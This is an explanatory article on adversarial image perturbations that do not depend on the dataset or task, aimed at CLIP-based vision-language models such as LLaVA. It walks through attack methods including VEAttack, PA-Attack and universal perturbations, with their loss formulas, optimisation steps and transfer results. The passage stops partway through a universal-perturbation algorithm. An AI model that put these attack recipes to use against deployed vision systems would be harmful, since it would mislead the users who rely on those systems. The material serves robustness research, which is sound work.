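# Adversarial attacks that do not depend on the dataset or the task: how they work, what they cost and how they are tested on vision-language models

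## What it means for an attack not to depend on a dataset or a task

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For images, the alteration, called a perturbation, is usually a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice. Vision-language models, which relate images to text, share this weakness with the image classifiers that came before them. Many attacks on them require the attacker to know the image, the question and the correct answer in advance. Others can be computed without knowing which images the model will receive, or whether it will classify them, search through them, describe them or answer questions about them.

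Such attacks are possible partly because many vision-language models build on the same few publicly released image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into numbers for the rest of the system. An attacker can therefore often study part of the target model without knowing anything about the application around it.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes adversarial examples as evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes only the input to a trained model. It credits two research groups with independently finding an effective way to compute such examples using gradients in 2013.

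The standard procedure today is projected gradient descent. The attacker chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing, and computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase it. The attacker then takes a small step, changing every pixel value slightly in that direction, trims any change that has grown too large, and repeats the process from the altered image. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 steps for each photograph, and *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) uses 50.

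The trimming enforces the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel value. A digital photograph normally stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, and papers give the budget as a fraction of that range. At ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of at most about 3 per cent of the range. The limit applies to each number separately, so an attack can change all 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 pixel image at once. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among its entries.

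Budgets vary between papers. Mei and colleagues run their main tests at 2/255 and 4/255, Pulfer and colleagues use 8/255, and *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) allows 12/255. An attack that succeeds at 12/255 may fail at 2/255, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its budget.

Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds when the output is wrong in any way at all. A targeted attack has to produce one particular output that the attacker chose beforehand. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the two goals as optimisation problems. Let F be the model, x the input, and L a loss that grows as two outputs come to differ:

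- untargeted: choose δ to maximise L(F(x + δ), y_true), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
- targeted: choose δ to minimise L(F(x + δ), y_target), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Untargeted attacks are easier because far more captions are wrong than match the attacker's chosen sentence. Most attacks that aim at every system built on a given encoder are untargeted. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports no earlier targeted work of this kind, although Huang and colleagues had already used a single perturbation to steer several vision-language models towards a chosen text.

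### What the attacker holds

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model under attack. NIST's definition includes the training data, but in work on vision-language models the term usually means that the attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, which the attacker needs to compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows none of the parameters. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, which in this field usually means the parameters of the image encoder but not those of the language model behind it.

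The victim is the model on which the finished attack is tested. An attacker without the victim's parameters can query it and learn from its replies, or work on a surrogate, which is a model or dataset that the attacker holds and uses in place of the victim's. A perturbation computed on the surrogate transfers if it also succeeds on the victim. Huang and colleagues, for instance, compute their perturbations on a pool of up to 64 surrogate encoders with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They then test the perturbations on nine other encoders and four complete vision-language models, none of which supplied an encoder to the pool.

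Researchers apply these labels inconsistently. The 2023 AdvCLIP paper describes its setting as "quasi-black-box" because the attacker has a public encoder but not the fine-tuned version that the victim runs. Huang and colleagues classify the same attack as white-box. Mei and colleagues use the term grey-box for an attacker with much the same access.

### CLIP and the models built on it

Most of these experiments use CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) as the encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length.

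CLIP is trained on batches of N image-text pairs. It compares every image in the batch with every text by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their two vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step involves more than a billion false pairs. CLIP is never given a fixed list of categories to learn.

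CLIP can still classify images. The user inserts each category into a template sentence, such as "A photo of a {object}" (*Generative Models*, 2026), and passes the sentences through the text encoder. CLIP predicts the category whose sentence vector is closest to the image vector. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training examples from the dataset in question. On ImageNet, it matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 classifier without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained.

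Many CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches. One of them, ViT-L/14, uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 pixel image yields 16 × 16 = 256 patches. The encoder produces one vector for each patch, called a patch token, and one vector that summarises the whole image, called the class token. Zero-shot classification uses the class token.

A large vision-language model, or LVLM, generally relies on the patch tokens instead. It joins an image encoder to a language model by way of an alignment layer, which converts image features into the format that the language model takes as input. In the notation of Mei and colleagues, an image v passes through the encoder to give patch tokens z_v = f_V(v), and these pass through the alignment layer to give z_m = f_A(z_v). The language model receives z_m together with the user's words, z_t, and generates an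 answer y one token at a time:

p(y | z_m, z_t) = ∏ p(y_i | y_<i, z_m, z_t)

In LLaVA, an open LVLM that appears in many of these experiments, the alignment layer turns each patch vector of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096. In models of this design, the language model receives only the encoder's processed version of the image, never the pixels, and the encoder does not receive the user's question. For a given image, z_v is therefore the same whether the user wants a caption or an answer, and task-independent attacks exploit this.

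### The usual tasks and how to compare damage across them

Researchers mostly test such attacks on four tasks. One is zero-shot classification, scored by accuracy on ImageNet and smaller collections of, for example, food, cars or traffic signs. Another is image-text retrieval, in which the model has to find the right caption for an image among many, or the right image for a caption. A common score is the share of queries for which the model ranks the correct match first. The standard retrieval datasets are Flickr30k and COCO; *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that COCO has 164,000 images with about five captions each.

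The same two datasets are used for captioning, where the model writes its own description of an image. Captions are usually scored with CIDEr, which measures how closely the description matches those that people wrote for the image. It is not a percentage and can exceed 100. Datasets for visual question answering include VQAv2, TextVQA (whose questions require reading text in the picture) and OK-VQA (whose questions require outside knowledge), all scored by accuracy.

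CIDEr points and percentage points of accuracy do not compare directly. Researchers therefore often report the relative drop, the fall in the score divided by the clean score:

relative drop = (s_clean − s_adv) / s_clean

LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 115.5 for captioning on clean COCO images, but only 7.1 under the attack by Mei and colleagues at ε = 4/255, a relative drop of 93.9 per cent. On VQAv2, the same attack lowers the model's accuracy from 74.5 to 38.4, a relative drop of 48.5 per cent. In relative terms, the attack therefore harms captioning about twice as much as question answering. The raw falls of 108.4 and 36.1 points cannot be compared directly because the two scores use different scales.

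The term "attack success rate" has more than one meaning. Huang and colleagues use it for the result of exactly this formula. In their retrieval tests, Mei and colleagues use it for the share of queries whose correct match no longer appears among the top results. The relative drop is an average over a whole test set, so it does not show whether the model failed on the same picture in two tasks.

### A general method and a general perturbation

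The claim that an attack "works on any dataset and any task" can mean two different things. Let W(δ, D, t) mean that perturbation δ works on dataset D at task t.

- General method: ∀(D, t) ∃δ such that W(δ, D, t). For every dataset and task, the procedure finds some perturbation that works.
- General perturbation: ∃δ such that ∀(D, t), W(δ, D, t). There is one perturbation that works for every dataset and task.

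The two lines differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", but the order determines whether the perturbation can change with the target or must be the same for all of them. Whoever has a general perturbation also has a trivial general method, which is to return that perturbation every time, but having a general method does not guarantee a general perturbation. An attacker with only a general method has to do new work for each target, and may need the target's images, labels or questions to do it. A general perturbation can be computed before the attacker chooses a target, and anyone can then use it.

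No perturbation succeeds on every image, so saying that an attack "works" requires a threshold. For image classifiers, *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) calls a fixed pattern universal if adding it changes the predicted label for most natural images, where the attacker specifies the proportion that counts as "most". The paper contrasts this with ordinary adversarial examples, which require solving a new optimisation problem for each image. An attacker can add a universal perturbation to new images without further optimisation.

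A separate quantifier over images distinguishes attacks that the literature tends to describe in the same words. An ordinary task-loss attack, which changes the pixels to increase the error on one task's output, has the order ∀x ∀t ∃δ, meaning that it uses a new perturbation δ for each image x and each task t.

Pulfer and colleagues treat a vision system as a shared backbone f with a task head g on top, so that its output is g(f(x)). A task-specific attack needs g because it measures the error in the final output. Their attack ignores g and makes the features f(x + δ) point as far away as possible from the original features f(x). The same perturbation δ then serves for the head of every task t, but only on the image x for which they computed it (∀x ∃δ ∀t). They call the attack "task-agnostic". Mei and colleagues call theirs, which has the same order of quantifiers, "downstream-agnostic".

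Two years earlier, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, had used that very word for something stronger. Their attacker holds a pre-trained encoder and a surrogate dataset, and knows neither the data on which the encoder was trained nor the dataset and task of the eventual user. The goal is a single perturbation, or a visible patch, that misleads whatever the user builds: ∃δ ∀D ∀t, on most of the images in each D. (Their tests are a little kinder than that. They pair two surrogate datasets with four user datasets, and in two of the eight pairings the attacker's dataset and the user's are the same.)

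Both senses can appear in one paper. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) presents GD-UAP, an objective that needs no training images and applies unchanged to networks for object recognition, segmentation and depth estimation. The objective generalises over tasks, but each run starts from one network and yields what Mopuri et al. call "task specific, image-agnostic" perturbations, so the order of quantifiers is ∀t ∃δ ∀x.

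An attack described as "agnostic" may still harm some tasks more than others. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) calls its attack on CLIP and other vision transformers task-agnostic because it uses no task's output. But disrupting the encoder's attention layers did more harm to captioning, segmentation and depth estimation, while disrupting its final embeddings did more harm to classification and retrieval. The attacker's choice of which part of the encoder to disrupt therefore affects which tasks suffer most. To understand what a paper is claiming, one has to check what the attacker must recompute when the image changes and what they must recompute when the task changes.

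### Four directions of transfer

Huang and colleagues split the question further and name four directions in which a single perturbation may carry over:

- cross-data: to other images, typically from the same dataset;
- cross-domain: to images from other datasets;
- cross-task: to tasks other than the one it was made for;
- cross-model: to models other than the surrogate.

A perturbation that transfers in all four directions has what has been called "super transferability". Success in one direction does not guarantee success in the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described their patterns as "doubly universal" because they worked on unseen images and unseen networks, but all the networks were ImageNet classifiers, so the claim did not cover other datasets or tasks. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests transfer across datasets and across models separately,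 so that a failure can be traced to one or the other. For datasets, it applies a patch made for LLaVA on one dataset to two others, still attacking LLaVA. For models, it tries a patch made for one LVLM on three more.

Perturbations computed for one image at a time cannot, by design, carry over to other images or datasets. An attack that targets the loss of one task can still do harm on another, but it is much weaker there. Mei and colleagues used APGD, an automated form of projected gradient descent, to attack LLaVA's answers on VQAv2, then had the model caption the altered images. The captioning score fell by 49.4 per cent, compared with 88.7 per cent when APGD targeted captions directly.

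The table below shows where four attacks fall on the four directions. The percentages are relative drops, and the captioning results are on COCO. Mei and colleagues measured the first two rows, with a budget of 4/255 for the task results and 16/255 for VEAttack's results on other models. Huang and colleagues measured the last two on victim models outside their surrogate pool, with a budget of 12/255 for X-Transfer. The budgets and victim models differ too much to rank the attacks by these figures.

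| Attack | Other images | Other datasets | Other tasks | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss attack, one image at a time (APGD) | No | No | Partly: made for VQAv2, it cuts captioning by 49% | Possible, but not a design goal |
| Feature-loss attack, one image at a time (VEAttack) | No | No | Yes: captioning 94%, VQAv2 48% | Uneven: captioning 43% on MiniGPT-4, 5% on Qwen-VL |
| Data-free universal perturbation (GD-UAP) | Yes, by design | Yes: 19–72% across eight classification datasets | Weakly: captioning 6–12% on four LVLMs | Yes: every figure in this row is for an unseen model |
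| Ensemble-trained universal perturbation (X-Transfer, 64 surrogates) | Yes, by design | Yes: 57–98% across the same eight | Yes: captioning 29–64% on the same four | Yes: every figure in this row is for an unseen model |

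## Attacking the shared image encoder instead of a task's answer

An ordinary attack on a large vision-language model computes its loss from a question and its correct answer, which ties the attack to one task. A feature-loss attack avoids this by measuring the damage at the image encoder's output. VEAttack, by Mei and colleagues, is a simple attack of this kind and has the fullest set of published measurements.

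### The task loss and the feature loss

For a photograph v, a question with tokens z_t and a correct answer y, a task-loss attack solves

maximise −log p(y | f_A(f_V(v + δ)), z_t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The term −log p is close to 0 when the model gives the correct answer a probability close to 1, and grows as that probability falls. To compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, the attacker must backpropagate through the language model, the alignment layer f_A and the encoder f_V, and so needs the parameters of all three.

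VEAttack solves

maximise −cos(f_V(v + δ), f_V(v)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here the clean features f_V(v) take the place of the correct answer. The attacker needs the photograph and the encoder's parameters, but no question, answer or language model, and does not even have to know what the photograph shows. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PA-Attack*, a follow-up to VEAttack, write the loss out as an average over the N patch tokens:

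loss = −(1/N) Σ_j cos(f_V(v)_j, f_V(v + δ)_j).

The idea is older than VEAttack. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) lowered the cosine similarity of every token in every layer of a public CLIP encoder, then tried the altered images on more than 20 models for segmentation (assigning a category to every pixel), object detection, captioning and question answering. They also compared this feature loss with a task loss, the training loss of the segmentation model SAN, at the same budget of 8/255. Images made with the task loss lowered SAN's score from 54.1 to 7.1, but lowered the CIDEr score of LLaVA's captions only from 106.9 to 100.7. Images made with the feature loss did slightly more harm to SAN, lowering its score to 6.1, and far more to LLaVA, lowering its score to 57.0, even though LLaVA uses a larger CLIP encoder than the one attacked.

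### The optimisation loop

The attack is projected gradient descent with the encoder's features in the loss. In the version that Mei and colleagues write out for PA-Attack, it runs as follows, leaving aside that attack's extra terms:

1. Run the clean photograph through the encoder and store its patch tokens.
2. Add faint random noise to the photograph.
3. Run the altered photograph through the encoder, compute the cosine similarity between each new token and its clean counterpart, and average the results.
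4. Take one gradient step that lowers this average, clip the result to the budget, and go back to step 3.

The noise in step 2 is necessary because without it the perturbed features would equal the clean ones. Their cosine similarity would then be at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so the attacker would have no direction to move in.

VEAttack changes each pixel value by 1/255 per step. At a budget of 4/255, a value can reach the limit in four steps, so the attack uses most of its 100 steps to revise which values to raise and which to lower. Much of the damage comes early, since Mei and colleagues measured a reduction of 84.4 per cent with only ten steps.

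### Whether the change reaches the language model

An alignment layer f_A converts the encoder's output z_v into z_m = f_A(z_v), which the language model receives. This layer could in principle discard the part of the features that the attack disturbed. Mei and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the layer is linear and loses no information.

Suppose the alignment layer multiplies each patch token by a matrix W. If the attack changes a token by Δr, the language model's input changes by ΔrW. A matrix stretches vectors more in some directions than in others. Its singular values are the stretching factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and if the smallest of them is σ_min, then ‖ΔrW‖ ≥ σ_min‖Δr‖ for every token. Squaring both sides, adding up over the tokens and taking the square root gives

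‖Δz_m‖_F ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖Δz_v‖_F,

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The bound is useful only if σ_min is greater than zero, which means that W sends no direction to zero. LLaVA's alignment layer produces longer vectors than it receives, so it has room to preserve every direction, and Mei and colleagues measured a σ_min of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

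An invented example with two patches, two features per patch and three outputs shows how the bound behaves. Let

W = [2, 0, 0; 0, 0.6, 0],

with singular values 2 and 0.6. Suppose that the attack changes one token by (3, 0) and the other by (0, 4). The total change has size √(9 + 16) = 5, so the bound guarantees a change of at least 0.6 × 5 = 3 after the projector. The actual changes are (6, 0, 0) and (0, 2.4, 0), with a total size of about 6.5. Had the attack moved the tokens by (0, 3) and (0, 4) instead, the change after the projector would have been exactly 3. And if the 0.6 in W were 0, those same movements would have left the language model's input untouched.

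The bound concerns the size of the change, whereas the attack lowers a cosine, but a lower cosine guarantees a larger minimum change. If the cosine between a clean token and its perturbed version is c, for c between 0 and 1, the token has moved by at least √(1 − c²) times its original length. A cosine of 0.6 therefore means the token has moved by at least 80 per cent of that length.

None of this guarantees a wrong answer, because the bound applies only up to the language model's input, and the model can give the same answer to different inputs. Mei and colleagues give the example of a question about a zebra's colour, which the language model can answer correctly from disrupted features because it associates zebras so strongly with black and white. The bound also takes the size of the feature change as given, so it does not show how large a change a budget of 4/255 can produce.

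Strictly, the proposition does not cover LLaVA-1.5, the model on which the attack was tried. The original LLaVA has a single projection matrix, as *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes, but *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. This network has a non-linear function between its layers and can in principle map two different features to the same output, so the smallest singular value of one matrix no longer gives a guarantee. Mei and colleagues provide better evidence by measuring the change in the features, which grew both before and after the alignment layer when they raised the budget.

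### Why patch tokens are the better target

Earlier encoder attacks often targeted the class token. AttackVLM-ii, for example, minimises the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed class tokens. But LLaVA uses the patch tokens, so an attack on the class token harms LLaVA only by also changing the patch tokens.

Mei and colleagues estimate how small these side effects are. In an attention layer, the new class token is a weighted sum over all tokens, plus its own previous value. With n patches and nearly equal weights, each patch contributes about 1/n of the sum. When the attacker pushes on the class token, each patch therefore receives only about 1/n of the push. A patch token's own output then changes for three reasons: its own input has moved, the other patches have moved, and the class token's input has moved. Each contributes about 1/n, so the patch token changes by about 3/n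 times as much as the class token. Combining n such changes by summing their squares gives

‖Δz_v‖_F / ‖Δz_cls‖ ≲ √n × 3/n = 3/√n.

CLIP ViT-L/14 divides a 224-pixel image into 256 patches, so the formula gives 3/16, or about 0.19. LLaVA-1.5, as Liu and colleagues released it, takes 336-pixel images, which have 576 patches, so the formula gives 3/24, or 0.125.

These ratios are rough. The 3 assumes that one of the layer's matrices stretches no vector by more than a factor of about 1, but Mei and colleagues measured 1.23. With that value, their formula gives about 4 instead of 3, and the ratio becomes 1/4. The proof also analyses only one attention layer and assumes that the others do not alter the size of the change. To carry the ratio past the projector, it divides one lower bound by another, which does not bound the ratio. Attention is also not really uniform, and PA-Attack works partly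 by exploiting its unevenness.

The experiment is more persuasive. Mei and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B with a budget of 4/255 and varied only which tokens entered the loss. The last column shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture.

| Tokens in the loss | COCO captions | VQAv2 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
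| Class token only | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Class and patch tokens | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| Patch tokens only | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |

Adding the class token to the loss weakened the attack, presumably because part of a fixed budget then went toward changing a vector that LLaVA does not use.

The choice of cosine matters about as much as the choice of tokens. The attack left a COCO score of 39.6 when it used Euclidean distance instead, and 34.3 when it used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the features as if they were probability distributions. On VQAv2 at 4/255, however, Kullback–Leibler divergence lowered accuracy to 33.2, compared with 38.4 for cosine, although Mei and colleagues describe cosine as the best measure throughout. Hu and colleagues suggest that cosine works well on CLIP because CLIP's training compares vectors by their direction. Consistent with this, their cosine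 loss outperformed a distance-based loss by about 23 percentage points in attacks on CLIP encoders, but by only about 11 on encoders of the same architecture trained for classification.

VEAttack targets the patch tokens, but it also works against zero-shot classification, which uses the class token. On CLIP ViT-B/32, Mei and colleagues found that it lowered mean accuracy over twelve datasets from 58.8 to 7.3 per cent at 4/255. An attack on the class token lowered it to 12.3 per cent, but that attack also used squared distance instead of cosine, so the difference can't be attributed to the choice of token alone. An attack that used the category names was the most effective, lowering accuracy to 1.3 per cent.

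### Results on three models

In their main test, Mei and colleagues attacked 500 random images per task on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and OpenFlamingo-9B, another open model with a CLIP encoder. The table gives scores averaged over the three models at ε = 4/255. Mei and colleagues ran VT-Attack, a rival encoder attack that also uses text, for 1,000 steps instead of 100.

| Test | No attack | AttackVLM-ii | VT-Attack | VEAttack | Relative drop, VEAttack |
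|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 104.8 | 21.2 | 18.0 | 5.8 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.6 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 5.1 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA | 33.3 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2 | 66.2 | 45.0 | 26.5 | 36.3 | 45.2% |
| POPE | 78.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 49.0 | 37.3% |

(For AttackVLM-ii on POPE, the paper prints an average of 45.0, but the scores it lists for the three models average 55.8.)

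The 75.7 per cent reduction that the abstract of *VEAttack* reports on "visual question answering" is for TextVQA alone. On VQAv2, VEAttack causes a 45.2 per cent drop, and VT-Attack does considerably more harm.

TextVQA asks about writing in the picture, which a model can seldom guess. Many VQAv2 questions have a short answer such as "yes" or a common colour, so a model can still guess correctly from the wording even when an attack has made the image useless. Mei and colleagues measured the language model's attention as it produced its output. In question answering, it gave the user's words an average attention of 0.47 and the image tokens 0.08. In captioning, the figures were 0.35 and 0.10. These figures are consistent with the model relying more on the wording in question answering, though the difference for the image tokens is small and attention is only a loose guide to what a model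 relies on. Hu and colleagues had also found question answering hard to disrupt. Their attack left two models with 67 per cent of their clean accuracy on average, which they attributed to shortcuts in the language of the questions.

### Comparison with attacks that use the answer

A feature loss saves computing time because the gradient does not pass through the language model. Mei and colleagues compared the computing time of VEAttack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with that of two white-box attacks, a single run of APGD on the task loss and a pipeline of several task-loss attacks. They gave the times in hours for whole datasets on one graphics processor, and estimated those for the white-box attacks from smaller samples.

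| Attack | Budget | COCO captions | Hours | TextVQA | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 115.5 | 1.3 | 37.1 | 0.4 |
| APGD, task loss | 4/255 | 13.1 | 25.5 | 8.1 | 22.7 |
| Task-loss pipeline | 4/255 | 3.1 | 41.9 | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| VEAttack, 100 steps | 4/255 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.7 |
| VEAttack, 50 steps | 8/255 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 4.1 |

VEAttack is about five times faster than the pipeline on COCO when both use a budget of 4/255 and VEAttack runs for its standard 100 steps. Mei and colleagues report that it is about eight times faster, but they compare the pipeline at 4/255 with VEAttack at 8/255 and 50 steps. Even at 8/255, VEAttack is weaker than the pipeline on both tasks.

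On COCO, VEAttack beats the single APGD run, even though APGD uses the correct captions and VEAttack does not. The pipeline's score of 3.1 suggests that APGD's 13.1 reflects the limits of a single run rather than of task losses in general. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline. It first runs APGD against several correct captions or answers in turn, using low-precision arithmetic to save time, and sets aside each image once its score has fallen far enough. It then attacks the remaining images at higher precision. For question answering, it also tries to force particular wrong answers.

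The comparison in *VEAttack* leaves out VQAv2, where the gap is widest. At 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 from 74.5 to 0.0, whereas VEAttack leaves it at 38.4. Destroying the image's features makes the model guess, and some guesses are right. Only a loss that contains the correct answer can push the model away from a correct guess, so an attack on the encoder alone will leave some answers correct however thoroughly it scrambles the features.

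Adding the language model to a feature-loss attack helps little. When Mei and colleagues extended the loss to the language model's internal states, the COCO score under attack went from 7.1 to 7.3 and the Flickr30k score from 6.3 to 5.4. The running time on COCO rose from 52 minutes to more than three hours.

### Encoders that make good surrogates

The attacks so far assume access to the victim's own encoder. To test what happens without that access, Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on three versions of CLIP ViT-L/14: the original and two, TeCoA and FARE, that researchers had fine-tuned on adversarial images to make them more robust. They then tested each set of images on models with various encoders. The table shows COCO captioning scores. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the three LLaVA columns and 16/255 for the others.

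| Encoder attacked | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with TeCoA | LLaVA with FARE | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 88.3 | 102.4 | 96.7 | 132.3 | 138.5 |
| CLIP | 3.7 | 92.2 | 100.4 | 55.2 | 124.9 | 131.2 |
| TeCoA | 22.1 | 25.3 | 25.1 | 11.0 | 96.4 | 102.7 |
| FARE | 38.7 | 54.5 | 48.6 | 8.9 | 88.0 | 101.4 |

Adversarial images computed on the original CLIP severely degrade LLaVA when it uses the same encoder, but are almost harmless when it uses a robust one. Perturbations computed on the robust encoders TeCoA or FARE harm every other model in the table, and they do far more damage than those from CLIP to the three models whose encoders are not versions of CLIP ViT-L/14. MiniGPT-4 loses 90.8 per cent of its score with images from FARE, compared with 43 per cent with images from CLIP. Mei and colleagues call this a "Möbius band", because making an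 encoder harder to attack also makes it more useful to an attacker. Their explanation is that a robust encoder ignores faint, encoder-specific patterns, so the optimisation has to find changes that disturb other encoders too.

LLaVA with the FARE encoder scores 48.6 under an attack computed on FARE itself, but 25.1 under an attack computed on TeCoA. An attacker with full knowledge of an encoder should do at least as well as one working from a substitute. VEAttack therefore fails to find the most harmful perturbations for FARE, and its results on robust encoders understate how vulnerable those encoders are.

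Replacing CLIP with FARE as the surrogate also helps in image-text retrieval. On ALBEF, a retrieval model with a different encoder, it raised VEAttack's success rate at text retrieval from 16.6 to 35.4 per cent. DRA, an attack designed for transfer, reached 27.8 per cent on ALBEF, though it still did better than VEAttack on a convolutional version of CLIP.

Some encoders make very poor surrogates. When Mei and colleagues attacked the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL at 16/255, those models' own captioning scores fell to 9.1 and 19.3. But the images made with mPLUG-Owl2's encoder left LLaVA's score at 114.5, about where it started, and those made with Qwen-VL's left it at 119.4, slightly above its clean score. These encoders' features cluster separately from CLIP's, which Mei and colleagues attribute to further training inside a particular vision-language model. An attacker who doesn't know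 which encoder the victim uses would do better with a robust CLIP than with the encoder of a newer system.

### Other losses on the same encoder

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* describes an attack on the attention weights in the encoder's last layer. For each patch, these weights determine how much every other patch contributes to its new vector. The loss multiplies each weight for the clean image by the corresponding weight for the altered image and adds up the products. No weight is negative, so the sum is smallest when the altered image has attention only where the clean image had none. A second term pushes the final embedding away from its clean value, and the attack rescales the two terms at every step so that neither dominates.

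The two terms suit different tasks and can differ widely in strength. At 8/255, the attention term lowered the COCO captioning score of BLIP-2, another vision-language model, from 129.1 to 7.9, while the embedding term lowered it to 19.4. On classification at 2/255, the embedding term was stronger, fooling a ViT-L/14 classifier on 98.1 per cent of images, compared with 83.5 per cent for the attention term. The combined loss did about as well as the better term on both tasks, with a captioning score of 7.2 and a classification success rate of 98.3 per cent. Like the original VEAttack, the combined attack depends heavily on using the target model's encoder. Perturbations computed on CLIP succeeded on only 2.4 per cent of text-retrieval queries against ALBEF.

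PA-Attack keeps VEAttack's cosine loss but gives the optimisation a more specific target. Mei and colleagues found that when the goal is only to move "away from the clean features", the optimisation tends to change a few tokens a great deal, which can leave enough of the image's other features intact for the model to answer questions about it. PA-Attack therefore runs 3,000 other photographs through the encoder, sorts their features into 20 clusters and averages each cluster to get a "prototype". It then moves the image's features towards the prototype they resemble least. It also gives more weight to the patches that receive the most attention from the class token, and recalculates these weights after 50 of its 150 steps.

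The improvement is mainly in question answering. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, with 150 steps for both attacks, the additions raised the relative drop from 77.9 to 86.3 per cent on TextVQA and from 48.8 to 56.4 per cent on VQAv2. The drop in captioning on COCO was already 94.8 per cent and rose only to 96.5 per cent.

These attacks do less damage to newer models. On Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, with a budget of 8/255 and 300 steps, PA-Attack caused an average relative drop of 38.0 per cent and VEAttack 33.4 per cent, compared with 84.9 and 81.0 per cent on LLaVA-1.5-7B at the same budget. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, because the tests on the newer models left out captioning, where these attacks do the most harm. But on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell only from 73.3 to 57.0.

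In August 2026, Zini, Addad and Kapusta reported more alarming results for recent models in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, though they allowed larger perturbations and used a looser test. Their attack maximised the squared distance between clean and perturbed features in Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision. They asked each model for a one-sentence description and had another language model judge whether its meaning had changed. At ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (12.75/255), the attack succeeded on 93.0 to 99.8 per cent of images. They did not test question answering, and a description's meaning can change while much of what the encoder extracted remains usable.

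An attack needs much less computation when it leaves out the language model. The encoder holds between 1.6 and 18 per cent of these models' parameters. In their tests on Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds per image, whereas optimising through the whole model took more than 20 minutes without success.

Zini and colleagues also tried a targeted version, which needs no question or answer either. It minimises the distance between the altered image's features and those of a randomly chosen second image, to make the model describe the second image. At the same budget, this worked on 41.2 per cent of image pairs for Granite-Vision, 26.4 per cent for FastVLM, 9.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.0 per cent for Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget to 0.20 raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL to 25.0 per cent but did not help against Phi-3.5-Vision.

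## One perturbation for every image and every dataset

VEAttack needs no question or answer, but it has to optimise a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is optimised once and then added to any image. Against an unknown victim model, it has to work on new images and on kinds of image the attacker did not have, such as traffic signs when the attack was built from photographs of animals. Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers and turned to CLIP about seven years later.

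### One pattern from a sample of photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write their condition for a universal pattern δ in terms of k(x), the label that the classifier gives to image x, and q, the share of images that the pattern has to fool:

P(k(x + δ) ≠ k(x)) ≥ q, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Their algorithm builds the pattern up from a sample of images:

1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Add δ to the next image in the sample. If the label changes, leave δ as it is.
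3. If the label stays the same, find the smallest extra change that carries this image over the classifier's decision boundary, the border in pixel space where the predicted label changes. Add that change to δ and trim δ to the budget.
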